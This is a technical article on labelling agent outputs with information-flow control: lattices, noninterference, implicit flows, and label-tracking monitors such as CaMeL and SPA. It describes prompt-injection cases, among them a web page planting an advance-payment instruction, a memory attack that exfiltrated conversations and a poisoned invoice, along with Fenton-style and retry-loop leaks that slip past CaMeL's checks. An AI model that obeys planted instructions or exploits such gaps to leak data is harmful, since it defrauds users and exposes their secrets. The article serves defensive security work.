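# Labelling text written by language models: noninterference, implicit flows and measures of leakage

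## Labels, and the job of labelling a model's text

Information-flow control is a group of computer security techniques that attach a label to each piece of data, carry the label along as programs copy and combine the data, and restrict where anything derived from it may go. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, dates the basic work to the 1970s and traces most of the early demand to the defence sector, whose shared computers held files of different secrecy levels. Researchers and software companies now apply these techniques to agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do next.

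Labelling a language model's text is harder than labelling values in an ordinary program, where somebody can, with patience, follow a value from one variable to another. A model takes in several documents and writes new sentences that need a label, but nobody can point to the line of code that carried a given fact from a document into a sentence.

### How text enters an agent's context

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model that uses tools on its own in a loop. A tool is an external function, such as a web search or a bank transfer. The model's context is everything it receives when it writes a reply: instructions, documents, tool results and its earlier replies.

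*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop. A conversation opens with a message from the developer and a task from the user. The surrounding program passes the whole history to the model as one string of text. The model returns either an answer or a request to call a tool with arguments the model has chosen. If it requests a tool, the program makes the call, appends the result to the history and passes the longer history back, repeating this until the model returns a final answer.

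So the model never acts directly. Ordinary code can inspect its request and refuse it before the action happens, and labels are used in this check. The trouble arises because the model's input is a single string, in which a sentence from a stranger's web page sits beside the user's instruction and may itself read like an instruction. Planting such sentences for an agent to find is called indirect prompt injection.

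A context is also temporary. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that each session of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, begins with a fresh context, and that notes the model writes for itself carry knowledge between sessions. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a similar arrangement for developers, in which the model creates, reads and updates files that persist between sessions. Information can also carry over through compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that is nearing the size limit and a new context starts from the summary. In each case the model's output later becomes its input, and by then the documents that shaped the output may no longer be in the context. Finding out later what shaped a note therefore requires a record made when the note was written.

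### Four labels and an ordering

That record is the label. The simplest useful version has two parts, integrity (trusted or untrusted) and confidentiality (public or confidential), so there are four possible labels.

The theory for combining labels comes from Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Her model has a set of security classes (here, the four labels), a relation that defines which class may flow to which, and an operator that gives the class of anything computed from data in two classes. Trusted data may flow to an untrusted place and public data to a confidential place, but not the reverse. Data may flow from one label to another only if both the trust and confidentiality parts of the labels allow it.

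| Label | Example | May flow to |
|---|---|---|
| trusted, public | a user's instruction | all four labels |
| trusted, confidential | an internal price list | itself; untrusted, confidential |
| untrusted, public | a supplier's web page | itself; untrusted, confidential |
| untrusted, confidential | text computed from the price list and the web page | itself only |

The examples use the default labels from Costa and colleagues: user messages are trusted and public, a corporate database is trusted and confidential, and the public web is untrusted and public. Somebody has to choose these starting labels, and the choices are coarse. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a version of GitHub's server for agents that marks files from public code repositories as public and untrusted, and files from private repositories as private and trusted. If an employee had pasted a stranger's text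 into a private repository, that text would start out wrongly labelled as trusted, and careful tracking afterwards would not correct the error.

The operator is the join, written ⊔: the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of the labels combined. With two-part labels the join works on each part separately. Combine the instruction with the price list:

(trusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, confidential) = (trusted, confidential)

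Both inputs are trusted, so the result is trusted; one is confidential, so the result is confidential. Now add the web page:

(trusted, confidential) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, confidential)

Here the result is a label that neither input had. Neither the price list nor the web page may flow to the other's label, and the only label above both is the most restrictive of the four.

Denning argued that the join has to behave this way if the rules are to be consistent. Suppose a system let a program store a + b in some container but forbade it to store a there. The program could set b to zero and store a + b, which would then equal a. The label of a result must therefore be at least as restrictive as the label of every input. It need not be more restrictive, because if a and b may each flow into containers of a given class, a program can combine them there, and barring their combination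 from that class would achieve nothing. A set of classes with such an operator, a lowest class and a consistent ordering forms a lattice.

Two of her other choices matter a good deal for text written by a model. She defined a flow broadly: information flows from one class to another whenever information in the first *affects* the value of information in the second. Copying is one way for that to happen. She also made the join independent of the function that does the combining. For any function f,

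label of f(a₁, …, aₙ) = label of a₁ ⊔ … ⊔ label of aₙ

and f may be an addition or a language model. The formula asks only what went in.

The ordering must also be transitive. If a program may copy a to b, and then b to c, it should be allowed to copy a to c directly. So a flow that the policy forbids stays forbidden when it passes through an intermediate container, such as a note in an agent's memory.

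### Confidentiality and integrity as duals

Sandhu illustrates the two parts with a payroll system. Confidentiality means that an employee cannot find out the boss's salary, and integrity means that an employee cannot change their own salary. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which applies an existing labelling library to agents, treats confidentiality as "who may observe this data?" and integrity as "what sources influenced this data?". Confidentiality limits where data goes, while integrity limits what may shape an action.

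Confidentiality and integrity were historically handled by two models. The Bell-LaPadula model stopped secrets from moving down to less secret places. Biba's model, set out in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), stopped unreliable data from moving up into reliable places. Sandhu explains that the two directions look opposite only because of which end of each scale is drawn at the top. If low integrity is drawn at the top, next to high confidentiality, permitted flows run upwards in both models, so one lattice and one check can serve for both. "Restrictive" can therefore describe both parts of a label, meaning that confidential data may go to fewer places and untrusted data may support fewer actions.

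The symmetry is easier to see if names replace the two-valued labels. Let confidentiality be the list of people who may read a document, and integrity the list of people who may have written to it. Costa and colleagues join reader lists by intersection and writer lists by union. If Ann, Ben and Cho may read one document, and Ben, Cho and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cho may read a text derived from both. If the same lists named writers instead, all four people could have influenced the text. In a Microsoft example that involves no attacker, an agent answering Alex's mail has read Priya's preview of the quarterly sales and an email from Marco, who is not cleared to see the figures. Only Alex may read a reply drafted after the agent has read both, so the agent cannot send it to Marco without asking.

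An older argument for why labels must travel with data comes from work on integrity. The MITRE report distinguishes direct threats, such as overwriting a protected file, from indirect ones, where a subsystem relies on data that somebody else corrupted earlier. It compares the first to a knife and the second to poison in food. According to the report, a system can guard against indirect threats only if it knows, at each access, the ultimate source of the information and the path it took.

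The duality has a limit. A program cannot leak a secret it has not read, but it can introduce low-integrity information without reading any, as Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides on Biba's model, points out. Language models do this whenever they misread an instruction or make up a figure, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes even when all the data is trusted. A "trusted" label on a model's text therefore means only that no untrusted source shaped it, not that the text is correct.

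### A note of sixty words

Suppose a company's purchasing assistant receives this instruction: compare a supplier's offer with what we pay now, and leave a note for tomorrow's order. It reads the internal price list and then the supplier's web page. It saves the following to memory:

> The supplier comparison is finished. Their standard offer looks workable for the spring order, and it costs less than our present arrangement, though not by enough to hurry. The delivery terms are acceptable. Open the talks slightly below their figure and expect to settle near it. Once the order is final, pay in full immediately; there is no need to wait for delivery.

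The note quotes neither document and contains no price, account number or web address. A search for phrases it shares with the sources would find nothing of interest. Which of the four labels should it carry?

The answer matters because a new session loads the note the next day. Suppose the company's payment tool accepts only trusted arguments, and its tool for writing to suppliers accepts only public text. Costa and colleagues give policies of both kinds.

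If the note is labelled (trusted, confidential), as though it drew only on the instruction and the price list, the payment tool will accept a request based on it. The company then pays in full before any goods arrive. There was nothing about advance payment in the user's instruction or the price list. It may have come from the web page, perhaps in text that no human visitor would notice, in which case the party receiving the money chose the terms.

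If the note carries only the web page's label, (untrusted, public), the assistant may give the substance of the note to the supplier. The supplier knows its own public price, so it can work out from "under our present arrangement, though not by enough to hurry" that the company now pays slightly more than that, which is most of what was meant to stay secret in the price list. A label of (trusted, public) permits both the payment and the disclosure. Only (untrusted, confidential) blocks both or sends them to a person for approval.

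Published work includes examples of both dangers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app in which text in an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the app's long-term memory, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, build their system around a delayed payment. On Monday an agent stores details from an invoice that contains an attacker's account, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". In a confidentiality test case from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast in one session and uses it in a report three days later. The invoice is easier to label than the sixty-word note because the account number passes through memory unchanged, so a system can label that one value. Any influence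 the sources had on the note is spread through newly written prose.

A label also has to outlast the session that produced it, and a plain text file would not preserve it. Girrens and Wang store each result with its label and restore the two together, so that the information is no more trusted in a later session than it was in the original one. *MemLineage* (2026) likewise attaches the label to the memory entry, and notes that without cryptographic protection, an adversary who can write to the memory store can change the labels.

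Labelling is meant to work without a person or model judging what the text says. The check depends only on the label, so a planted instruction is no more likely to pass if it is plausible or well hidden.

That only works if the labelling rule is sound, meaning that it never gives a label less restrictive than the guarantee requires. The strict form of the guarantee is noninterference, under which changing inputs that an observer may not depend on changes nothing that the observer sees. For programs whose workings are unknown, Sandhu advises assuming that information has flowed wherever it could. Applied to a language model, this gives whole-output taint, the rule that the entire reply carries the join of all labels in its context. The sixty-word note is therefore labelled (untrusted, confidential).

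The rule will often be too strict. If the assistant also saves a note in the same session that the user prefers short summaries, which it learned from the instruction, that note is labelled (untrusted, confidential) too, though probably neither the price list nor the web page influenced it. This is over-approximation, which means labelling data more restrictively than its real dependence requires so that no dependence is missed. Some designers choose not to over-approximate. *AgentKernel* (2026) labels each memory item according to the passages that support it, and accepts the risk that an attacker who blurs the boundaries between passages can leave an item with too permissive a label. It relies on a separate limit on the agent's actions to contain the damage.

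*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey, raises the opposite worry, that treating all derived content as untrusted, though safer, could prevent much of an agent's useful work. Girrens and Wang ran their label checks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks. Turning the checks on reduced the success rate of the attack they tested to zero, but the utility score fell from 53.0% to 29.0% in the mode where the planner sees the installed tools. The main cause of this fall was plans that passed untrusted tool results to actions requiring trusted input. Many legitimate tasks depend on outside data in this way, and even an exact label would have blocked some of them, so over-approximation does not account for the whole fall.

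## Stating what a label promises

The label "trusted" on the sixty-word note means that no untrusted source shaped it. But two engineers could easily disagree about whether a web page shaped a note that never quotes it. Noninterference lets them settle the question by changing the web page, running the assistant again, and checking whether anything the observer can see is different.

### Deleting the hidden user's commands

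The idea comes from work on multi-user computers. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) describes such a computer as a state machine. Users issue commands, each command moves the machine to a new state, and an output function determines what each user sees in that state. Some users are observers, and others, here called hidden users, must have no effect on what the observers see.

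Let w be the full history of commands, with the name of the user who issued each one. Let purge(w) be the same history after deleting every command from a hidden user. The hidden users do not interfere with an observer u if, for every possible history w,

what u sees after w = what u sees after purge(w)

In the paper's example, the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file F must not interfere with Ben, and F does not exist at the start. The system must then always report to Ben that F does not exist, even after Ann has created it and written text to it. A "permission denied" message that appeared only once F existed would break the guarantee, because Ben could infer that Ann had created it.

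The definition doesn't specify how the system achieves this. Goguen and Meseguer start from the flows that must not happen. They contrast this with methods that work out what could affect what and chain those possibilities together, which produces many cases that can never occur. Noninterference is a standard for judging whether the labels computed with Denning's join are right.

Noninterference covers only what users learn through the system's output function. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledge that users may learn things outside the system, and they leave out forbidden facts that somebody infers from permitted ones. If the purchasing company publishes its yearly spending and the quantity it bought, a supplier can divide the spending by the quantity to learn the average price, and this doesn't violate noninterference.

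### Comparing two runs

Deletion suits commands better than documents, because the purchasing assistant will always have a price list. It is more realistic to compare what the assistant wrote with what it would have written if the list had contained other figures. The two-run form makes this comparison by requiring that, if the inputs to two runs agree on everything the observer may depend on, the outputs agree on everything the observer sees.

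For a deterministic machine, the two forms are equivalent. If deleting hidden commands never changes the observer's view, then two histories that differ only in hidden commands give the same view, because they have the same purged version. Conversely, a history and its purged version differ only in hidden commands, so a guarantee about all such pairs includes the deletion test.

For the memory note, write M(i, p, s) for the text the assistant produces from the instruction i, the price list p and the supplier's page s, and suppose for now that the same inputs always give the same text. Anyone who labels the note trusted is claiming that

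M(i, p, s) = M(i, p, s′) for all i, p, s and s′

and anyone who labels it public is claiming that

M(i, p, s) = M(i, p′, s) for all i, s, p and p′

In the integrity equation, the supplier is the hidden user, and its page must have no effect on what the observer, the payment tool, receives. In the confidentiality equation, the supplier is the observer, and the company's price list must have no effect on anything the supplier sees.

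The note fails both tests, even without an attack. The user asked for a comparison, so a competent assistant must write something different if the supplier doubles its price. Noninterference does not distinguish this legitimate dependence from an injected instruction to pay in full immediately, because it tests only whether the text changed, not why. Neither equation has to hold for a label of (untrusted, confidential), so no pair of runs could prove that label wrong.

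The words "for all" cover every page the supplier could write, including pages that no ordinary supplier would publish. A note that stays the same across a hundred ordinary pages may still change when an attacker writes the page.

### When the same input gives different replies

Language models usually choose each token (a word or piece of a word) by sampling from a probability distribution. The assistant may therefore write two different notes from identical inputs, in which case the equations above would fail.

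One repair is a possibilistic version, which requires the set of outputs the observer might see to be the same for every hidden input. Volpano and Smith, in *Probabilistic Noninterference in a Concurrent Language*, show why this is too weak once the probabilities are known. Their program has a secret x, which is 0 or 1, and a public variable y. Two threads run side by side. One does some extra work if x is 1 and, in either case, then sets y to 1. The other does a little work and sets y to 0. The thread that finishes last determines y, and either can finish last whatever x is, so the set of possible results does not depend on the secret.

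If a coin flip decides which thread takes the next step, the probability that y ends as 1 depends on x. In the smallest version of the program, it is 1/2 when x is 0 and 13/16 when x is 1. With longer pieces of work, the program copies x into y almost every time. Volpano and Smith therefore require the joint probability distribution of the public results to be independent of the secret inputs. They achieve this here by making the secret-dependent branch run as a single step, so the other thread cannot get ahead during it.

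The possibilistic version would guarantee almost nothing for a language model. A model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every token some probability, however small, so every context can in principle produce every reply. The set of possible notes is therefore the same with any price list, even if the assistant states the confidential price in nearly every note it writes.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives another reason for caution. A system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit has the same possible outputs whatever the secret is. Programmers can normally remove some of a specification's choices safely when they turn it into a program, but here that could leave a program that always outputs the secret. Someone who checked only a model's possible replies, and then set it to always take the most likely token, would run the same risk.

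Probabilistic noninterference compares the whole distribution. Let c and c′ be two contexts that differ only in their hidden parts. Then for every reply y and every such pair,

P(y given c) = P(y given c′)

Gray (1992) developed a general model of probabilistic systems and gave two definitions of information-flow security in it. In *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems*, Gray and Syverson instead used a logic of time, probability and knowledge, and showed that their definitions of perfect security were equivalent to earlier ones.

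The condition allows outputs to vary, and even allows a program to compute them from the secret. Boston University course slides use the example of the one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key of the same length. With a one-bit message, the cipher flips the bit if a fair coin lands heads. The result is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the message was, so an observer who sees only the result learns nothing about the message, but one who also sees how the coin landed can recover it. The distribution therefore has to cover everything the observer sees, taken together, because an assistant's note might reveal nothing by itself but a good deal when read beside a log of the same run.

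### Why one reply cannot certify a label

Some security rules apply to each run separately. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is "Do not write to the network after reading a file", and an auditor can tell from a run's log whether that run complied. They call such a rule a trace property, where a trace is the record of one execution. Noninterference is not a trace property, because whether one run is acceptable depends on what other runs do. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the word "hyperproperty" for a property of a set of runs.

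A reviewer therefore cannot confirm the label on the sixty-word note just by reading the note. The advice to pay in full immediately might appear whatever the supplier's page contains, so the page would not be its cause. But a bland sentence such as "The delivery terms are acceptable" might appear only when the page contains a certain phrase.

Two runs of a deterministic program can prove a violation if they differ only in a hidden input and the observer sees different results. Proving that no violation exists requires an argument about every such pair of runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a method that combines a program with a copy whose variables are renamed, then proves that if the public variables of the two copies match at the start, they match at the end. The proof covers every pair because it is based on the code. It is hard to see how to do the same for a large language model,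 whose code performs the same arithmetic on every document and whose behaviour depends on billions of learned weights.

With a sampled model, even two different replies prove nothing. Suppose we sort the assistant's notes into those that recommend ordinary payment terms and those that recommend paying in advance. With the supplier's original page, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10. After the supplier adds a sentence that no human visitor would notice, they are 0.85 and 0.15. The page interferes with the note. Yet if we draw one note from each context, the chance that they make the same recommendation is

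0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78

If the added sentence had no effect, two notes would agree with probability 0.90² + 0.10² = 0.82 and disagree with probability 0.18. A tester therefore learns almost nothing from seeing whether one pair agrees.

More runs help, slowly. A standard calculation gives the number needed in each context to detect this gap, if we accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of noticing a real difference:

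n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and the 80% power. With about 680 runs per context, the tester would still miss the difference one time in five. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, smaller gaps need many more runs, and telling 0.90 from 0.895 takes about 58,000 per context.

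This test covers only one pair of pages, but the label must also hold for any other page the attacker might write. Sorting the notes into two kinds also hides any effect on their wording, which a later reader or model might pick up. Tests can show that a label is false, and they can support an approximate promise that lets the probabilities differ by a stated amount, but finding no gap does not prove that the probabilities are exactly equal.

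### Runs that never finish

Most tools for checking information flow in programs enforce a slightly weaker promise, called termination-insensitive noninterference. It compares two runs only if both finish, so it ignores anything an observer could learn from a program that hangs. For example, a program might loop forever if a secret is zero and otherwise set a public variable to zero. The public variable has the same value whenever the program finishes, so the program passes. But an observer who can tell whether it finished learns whether the secret is zero, which is one bit of information.

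People often defended the exemption by arguing that a leak of one bit per run is tolerable. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues showed in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* that this defence fails when a program produces output as it runs. In their example, a program counts upwards from zero on a public channel. After each number, it checks whether it has reached the secret, and if so it loops forever. If the secret is 4,127, the observer sees the numbers from 0 to 4,127 and then no further output.

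Established tools accept this program. The counting loop does not depend on the secret, so it may produce public output. The branch that depends on the secret produces no output, so the tools do not flag it either. Replacing the endless loop with a crash would have the same effect.

Askarov and colleagues then showed that, under the weaker promise, an observer may learn something from the fact that a program produced another output, but nothing from the output's value. In the counting program, the observer already knows that 4,127 follows 4,126, and learns only that the program got that far. An attacker can therefore do no better than try the possible secrets one after another. This would take too long for a long random key, because each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. The weaker promise gives little protection to a price or a yes-or-no answer, and a program of this kind can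 leak a 32-bit number in seconds.

The stricter alternative, termination-sensitive noninterference, also requires that if one run of a pair finishes, so does the other. It is harder to check because a tool must either prove that loops end, which is difficult, or forbid loops whose length depends on a secret, which rules out many useful programs.

A version of this problem arises in agents, because a security check that blocks an action can stop a run. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a termination-insensitive probabilistic guarantee for programs that call a model. It also identifies the problem in CaMeL, a system in which a model writes code and an interpreter tracks labels as the code runs. The interpreter sits inside an ordinary retry loop that does not track labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and the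 loop can respond to the outcome by trying again, so each attempt leaks one bit. If each attempt tests whether a confidential price is above or below the middle of the remaining range, twenty attempts are enough to identify one price among about a million.

A promise about a single run therefore needs a limit on retries, or a label on the result of each attempt. Deployed agents also tend to have time limits, which turn an endless run into a visible error message. If the observer can see this message, two runs that differ in whether it appears have different outputs, and the exemption for unfinished runs no longer applies.

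### What to write down before labelling

"This note is trusted" is an incomplete claim until somebody has named the observer, what it sees, and the inputs that may vary. Goguen and Meseguer put the needs of the people who use a system at the start of their method and the proof at the end, and they regard only the proof as purely mathematical. For the purchasing assistant, the record might look like this:

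| | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | the payment tool | the supplier |
| What it sees | payment requests, their arguments, and whether one arrives | messages, when they arrive, visits to its website, and whether the assistant goes silent |
| What may vary | anything on the supplier's page, including whether there is a page | every figure in the price list, and the number of entries |
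| What stays the same | the instruction, the price list, the model and its settings | the instruction, the supplier's page, the model and its settings |

The second row is the easiest to get wrong. Costa and colleagues assume that an adversary cannot read the exchanges between the agent and its model, but may be able to see tool calls, their arguments and their effects. Their example is a web search that shows up in a website's visitor statistics. If the assistant visits the supplier's delivery page only when the current contract is about to run out, the supplier can learn this from its own server log before anyone sends it a message.

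A designer also has to decide whether the label covers timing. Volpano and Smith's single-step rule hides a delay from the other threads of the same program, but an outside observer who times the program might still notice it. For example, the model may take longer to read a longer price list, so its reply to the supplier may arrive later. The designer can include arrival times in what the supplier sees and try to even them out, or exclude them and say so. The same choice applies to refusals. If the assistant declines to answer only when the answer would reveal a low price, the supplier can infer from a refusal that the price is low.

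The range of permitted variation matters just as much. If the price list may vary only in its figures, the promise does not protect the number of products the company buys. If the supplier's page may vary only in its visible text, the test does not cover an instruction in the page's hidden code. Allowing the page to be absent brings back the 1982 deletion test. This may expose a difference that no pair of pages would, for example if the assistant writes a note only when it finds something to compare.

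The designer should also record which promise the system enforces. Costa and colleagues enforce explicit secrecy, which covers information passed by copying a value or computing with it, but not information passed by a decision, such as whether the assistant wrote to the supplier.

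## Finding the flows that run through decisions

A purchasing assistant can tell a supplier something about a confidential price without copying a single digit of it, just by writing to the supplier or staying silent. Two short programs show why this is harder to label than copying. In both, h is a secret bit and l is a variable the observer can read:

l := h

if h then l := 1 else l := 0

Each program leaves l equal to h. The program l := h is an explicit flow, and Denning's join handles it by giving l the label of the value on the right. The if-statement assigns l only the constants 1 and 0, which are public, so a tool that labels l from the assigned value alone would label it public. This is an implicit flow, because the information reaches l through the choice of which assignment to run.

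Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, dealt with this by tracking decisions as well as values. The program-counter label is the label of the decisions that led execution to the current point. It starts as public. At "if h" it becomes the join of its old value and the label of h, and it then counts towards every assignment in either branch:

label of l = program-counter label ⊔ label of the assigned value = confidential ⊔ public = confidential

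Where the two branches meet, the program-counter label returns to its earlier value, because the code after that point runs whichever branch was taken. The rule also applies to integrity. If a web page determines which branch runs, everything the branch assigns is untrusted, even a constant that the developer typed.

### The branch that did not run

A monitor that applies this rule as a program runs can still miss a flow. Fenton gave the standard example in *Memoryless Subsystems* (1974). Here x is secret, and y and z start out public:

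```
y := true
z := true
if x then y := false
if y then z := false
```

Suppose the monitor relabels a variable only when the program actually assigns to it.

| Line | Run with x true | Run with x false |
|---|---|---|
| y := true, z := true | y and z are true and public | y and z are true and public |
| if x then y := false | y becomes false and confidential | no assignment runs; y stays true and public |
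| if y then z := false | y is false, so no assignment runs; z stays true and public | y is true and public, so z becomes false and public |
| Result | z is true and public | z is false and public |

In both runs z ends up public and equal to x. The monitor labelled every executed assignment correctly, but an assignment that does not happen also carries information. When x is false, y keeps its old value because x is false, but the monitor leaves y's label unchanged because no instruction touched y.

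The labels also differ between the runs, because y is labelled confidential when x is true and public when x is false. Anyone who could read y's label would learn x without looking at any variable's value.

### Why sound systems over-approximate

Ideally a checker would label l confidential exactly when l depends on h, but no checker can do this for every program. Suppose we add l := h to the end of any program Q. This assignment makes l depend on h only if Q finishes, so an exact checker would have to work out whether Q finishes, and no algorithm can do that for every Q.

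A further difficulty for a monitor is that it follows only one path through the program. Determining whether l depends on h requires knowing what would have happened on the other path, and the monitor has no record of that.

Sound systems therefore label a variable as dependent whenever it might be. The price is that they reject some harmless programs, such as this one:

if h then l := 1 else l := 1

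Here l is 1 whatever h is, so the program satisfies noninterference. But the program-counter label is confidential in both branches, so a system that keeps l public must refuse the program or stop it. A designer could add an exception for identical constants, but that would not help if one branch assigned 1 and the other performed a long calculation that always gives 1. Similarly, if the purchasing assistant compared a supplier's offer with the confidential price and then sent "Thank you for your offer" in either case, the rule would block the message even though it reveals nothing about the price.

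### Reading both branches, or stopping the run

One remedy is to check the code before it runs. In *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, Volpano, Irvine and Smith (1996) give each variable a fixed label and check both branches of every decision. Their rules accept an assignment only if the program-counter label and the value's label may both flow to the variable's label. In Fenton's program, the line "if x then y := false" is therefore accepted only if y is confidential, and the next line only if z is too. If the programmer declared z public, the checker rejects the program before it runs, whatever the value of x. They also proved that every program their rules accept satisfies noninterference, which nobody had satisfactorily established for Denning's analysis.

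Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Efficient Purely-Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, keep the monitor but add a rule now known as no-sensitive-upgrade. If a program tries to write to a public variable under a confidential decision, the monitor stops the run. Fenton's program then stops at y := false when x is true, and finishes with z false when x is false. The observer never receives a public z equal to true, but can infer that x is true by noticing that the run stopped. Termination-insensitive noninterference permits this leak.

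A programmer can avoid the stop by raising labels before the decision, but must raise every label that needs it. If only y is confidential from the start, the run with x true finishes, but the run with x false stops at z := false, because the decision on y is confidential and z is still public. If y and z are both confidential from the start, both runs finish and z correctly carries a confidential label.

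Garby and colleagues apply the rule to a conversation with a model. Their example program first sends the model a message telling it to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, the program sends a second message telling the model to set x to true. It then sends a last message requesting the value of x. Their interpreter stops the run when the program tries to add the second message, because the conversation is public and the decision to add the message depends on the secret. Relabelling the conversation as secret at that point would not prevent the leak, because when the secret is false the program never adds the message and the conversation stays public.

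They also prove a limit on how much a stopped run can reveal. Each possible observation of a finished run may have a different probability under two different secrets. Half the sum of the absolute differences, called the statistical distance, is never more than the average of the two probabilities that the run fails to finish. If a check stops 2% of runs with one secret and none with the other, the distance is at most 1%. Frequent blocking therefore weakens the guarantee and also annoys users.

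Each remedy accepts some things that the other rejects. A checker that reads both branches rejects a program for a bad assignment in a branch that never runs in practice, while a monitor allows every run that avoids that branch. A monitor that follows the no-sensitive-upgrade rule stops a program that changes y under a secret decision but never shows y to anyone. A static analysis that lets labels change from line to line accepts that program.

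Russo and Sabelfeld (2010), in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*, proved that no purely dynamic monitor can close this gap. A purely dynamic monitor looks only at the commands that a run executes. It cannot be sound and also accept every program that such a static analysis accepts. Fenton's program, followed by a line that publishes z, shows why:

- In the run with x false, the monitor observes a test of x after which nothing happens, then the assignment z := false. A harmless program whose first branch is empty would produce exactly this run. The static analysis accepts that program, so the monitor must allow the run.
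- In the run with x true, the monitor observes y := false, then a test of y after which nothing happens. A harmless program whose second branch is empty would produce exactly this run, so the monitor must allow it too.

If the monitor allows both runs, z reveals x. A sound monitor must therefore stop at least one of them, which means also stopping a harmless program. Hybrid monitors avoid this limit by reading the code of the branch that the run skipped. When x is false, a hybrid monitor would find y := false in the skipped branch and raise y's label.

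### Two leaks in CaMeL

This old problem arises in CaMeL's interpreter, which tracks labels in code written by a model. Garby and colleagues start with a program that emails the word "rich!" to an outsider if an account balance exceeds a threshold. The text of the email is constant, but CaMeL blocks the call because whether the email is sent depends on the confidential balance.

They then rewrite the program along Fenton's lines, using two variables, tmp and rich. If the balance exceeds the threshold, the program sets tmp to false and so skips the line that would have set rich to false. CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs, so rich stays true and keeps its public label. The program then tests rich and sends the email, which CaMeL allows because of that label. If the balance is lower, rich becomes false and no email goes out, so the recipient learns the same information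 that the blocked program would have revealed.

The other leak is through CaMeL's untracked retry loop. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's designers acknowledge this problem and censor error messages to reduce it, but without a formal guarantee. Censoring hides why an attempt failed but not that it failed, since the loop retries only after a failure. CaMeL also has no soundness theorem for the programs it runs, and its designers call formal work a "crucial direction".

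Garby and colleagues put the retry loop inside the tracked program instead. After one failure involving untrusted data, every later attempt would then be untrusted, so their agent tests its code on artificial data until it works before running it on real data. Failures during testing do not depend on confidential or untrusted data. But testing does not raise label errors, so the monitor may still stop code that passed the tests.

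CaMeL's tracking wrongly accepts the example programs, but an attacker would still need a way to get one of them to run. The model that writes the code doesn't read untrusted documents, so an instruction planted in one cannot directly dictate the program. A test by Garby and colleagues suggests another route. They switched off CaMeL's policy checks and asked it to follow the instructions in a file precisely. The model wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool. An attacker who controlled the file could then choose the tool calls, even though the model wrote the loop without reading the file. Attacks succeeded this way in two trials.

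### Decisions that an agent makes

Agents make decisions of this kind constantly, and most of them never appear as an if-statement.

| Decision | How it can reveal confidential data | How untrusted data can shape it |
|---|---|---|
| Which tool to call | The assistant requests a quote from a second supplier only when the current contract is expensive | A web page leads the assistant to pay by bank transfer instead of by card |
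| Whether to refuse | The assistant refuses a delivery date only when stocks are low | A planted warning makes the assistant refuse an order that the user wanted |
| How often to retry | The assistant lowers its offer until the total fits a confidential budget, so the number of offers hints at the budget | A website returns false errors until the assistant has placed the order twice |
| What to leave out | The assistant sends no reminder when it has a cheaper alternative | A supplier's page persuades the assistant not to look at a rival's price |

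Omissions are the hardest of these to control. A check on tool calls runs only when the agent requests a call. If an untrusted page persuades the agent to skip a call, the check doesn't run and there is nothing to label, as with the missing assignment in Fenton's program.

The remedies for programs also depend on having every branch written down. A hybrid monitor can read the branch that a program skips, but when a model reads a price list and decides to call one tool, no text states which tool it would have called if the prices had been different. A designer can either assume that the decision depended on everything in the model's context, or require the model to write its decisions as code before it reads the data, so that a checker can examine every branch.

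### Checking a whole plan before it runs

In Girrens and Wang's SPA, a model receives the user's request and writes out its decisions in a complete plan before any tool runs. The plan may contain only six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, have an isolated model process text, show something to the user, branch on a condition, or loop over a collection. Conditions may compare values or test whether a value exists, but may not include arithmetic or functions the model has defined. These limits let a checker read every dependence directly from the plan.

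The checker walks through the plan with a program-counter label that starts as the label of the user's request. For each step it computes

label to check = program-counter label ⊔ labels of all variables the step uses

and compares the result with what the tool may receive. At a condition, it adds the label of the compared values to the program-counter label and checks both branches, because it doesn't know which one will run. In a loop, the body takes on the label of the collection, since the number of repetitions may reveal how many items the collection holds.

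Suppose the purchasing assistant's plan is to fetch a supplier's price, compare it with the internal price list, and send "We accept your standard offer" if the supplier is cheaper. The message text was in the plan from the start, so it is labelled (trusted, public). The condition compares an untrusted, public price with a trusted, confidential one, so the program-counter label in the branch is (untrusted, confidential). If the email tool accepts only public data, SPA rejects the plan before the assistant fetches anything.

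Fenton's program cannot be written directly in SPA's language. A plan may set each variable only once along any path, and a variable created inside a branch does not exist outside it, so a plan cannot change y in one branch and test it later. A plan might still do something similar through tools, by writing to a file in a branch and reading the file afterwards. Whether SPA catches this flow depends on the labels its deployer has given those tools. Girrens and Wang treat these labels as trusted and acknowledge that incorrect ones can let unsafe plans through.

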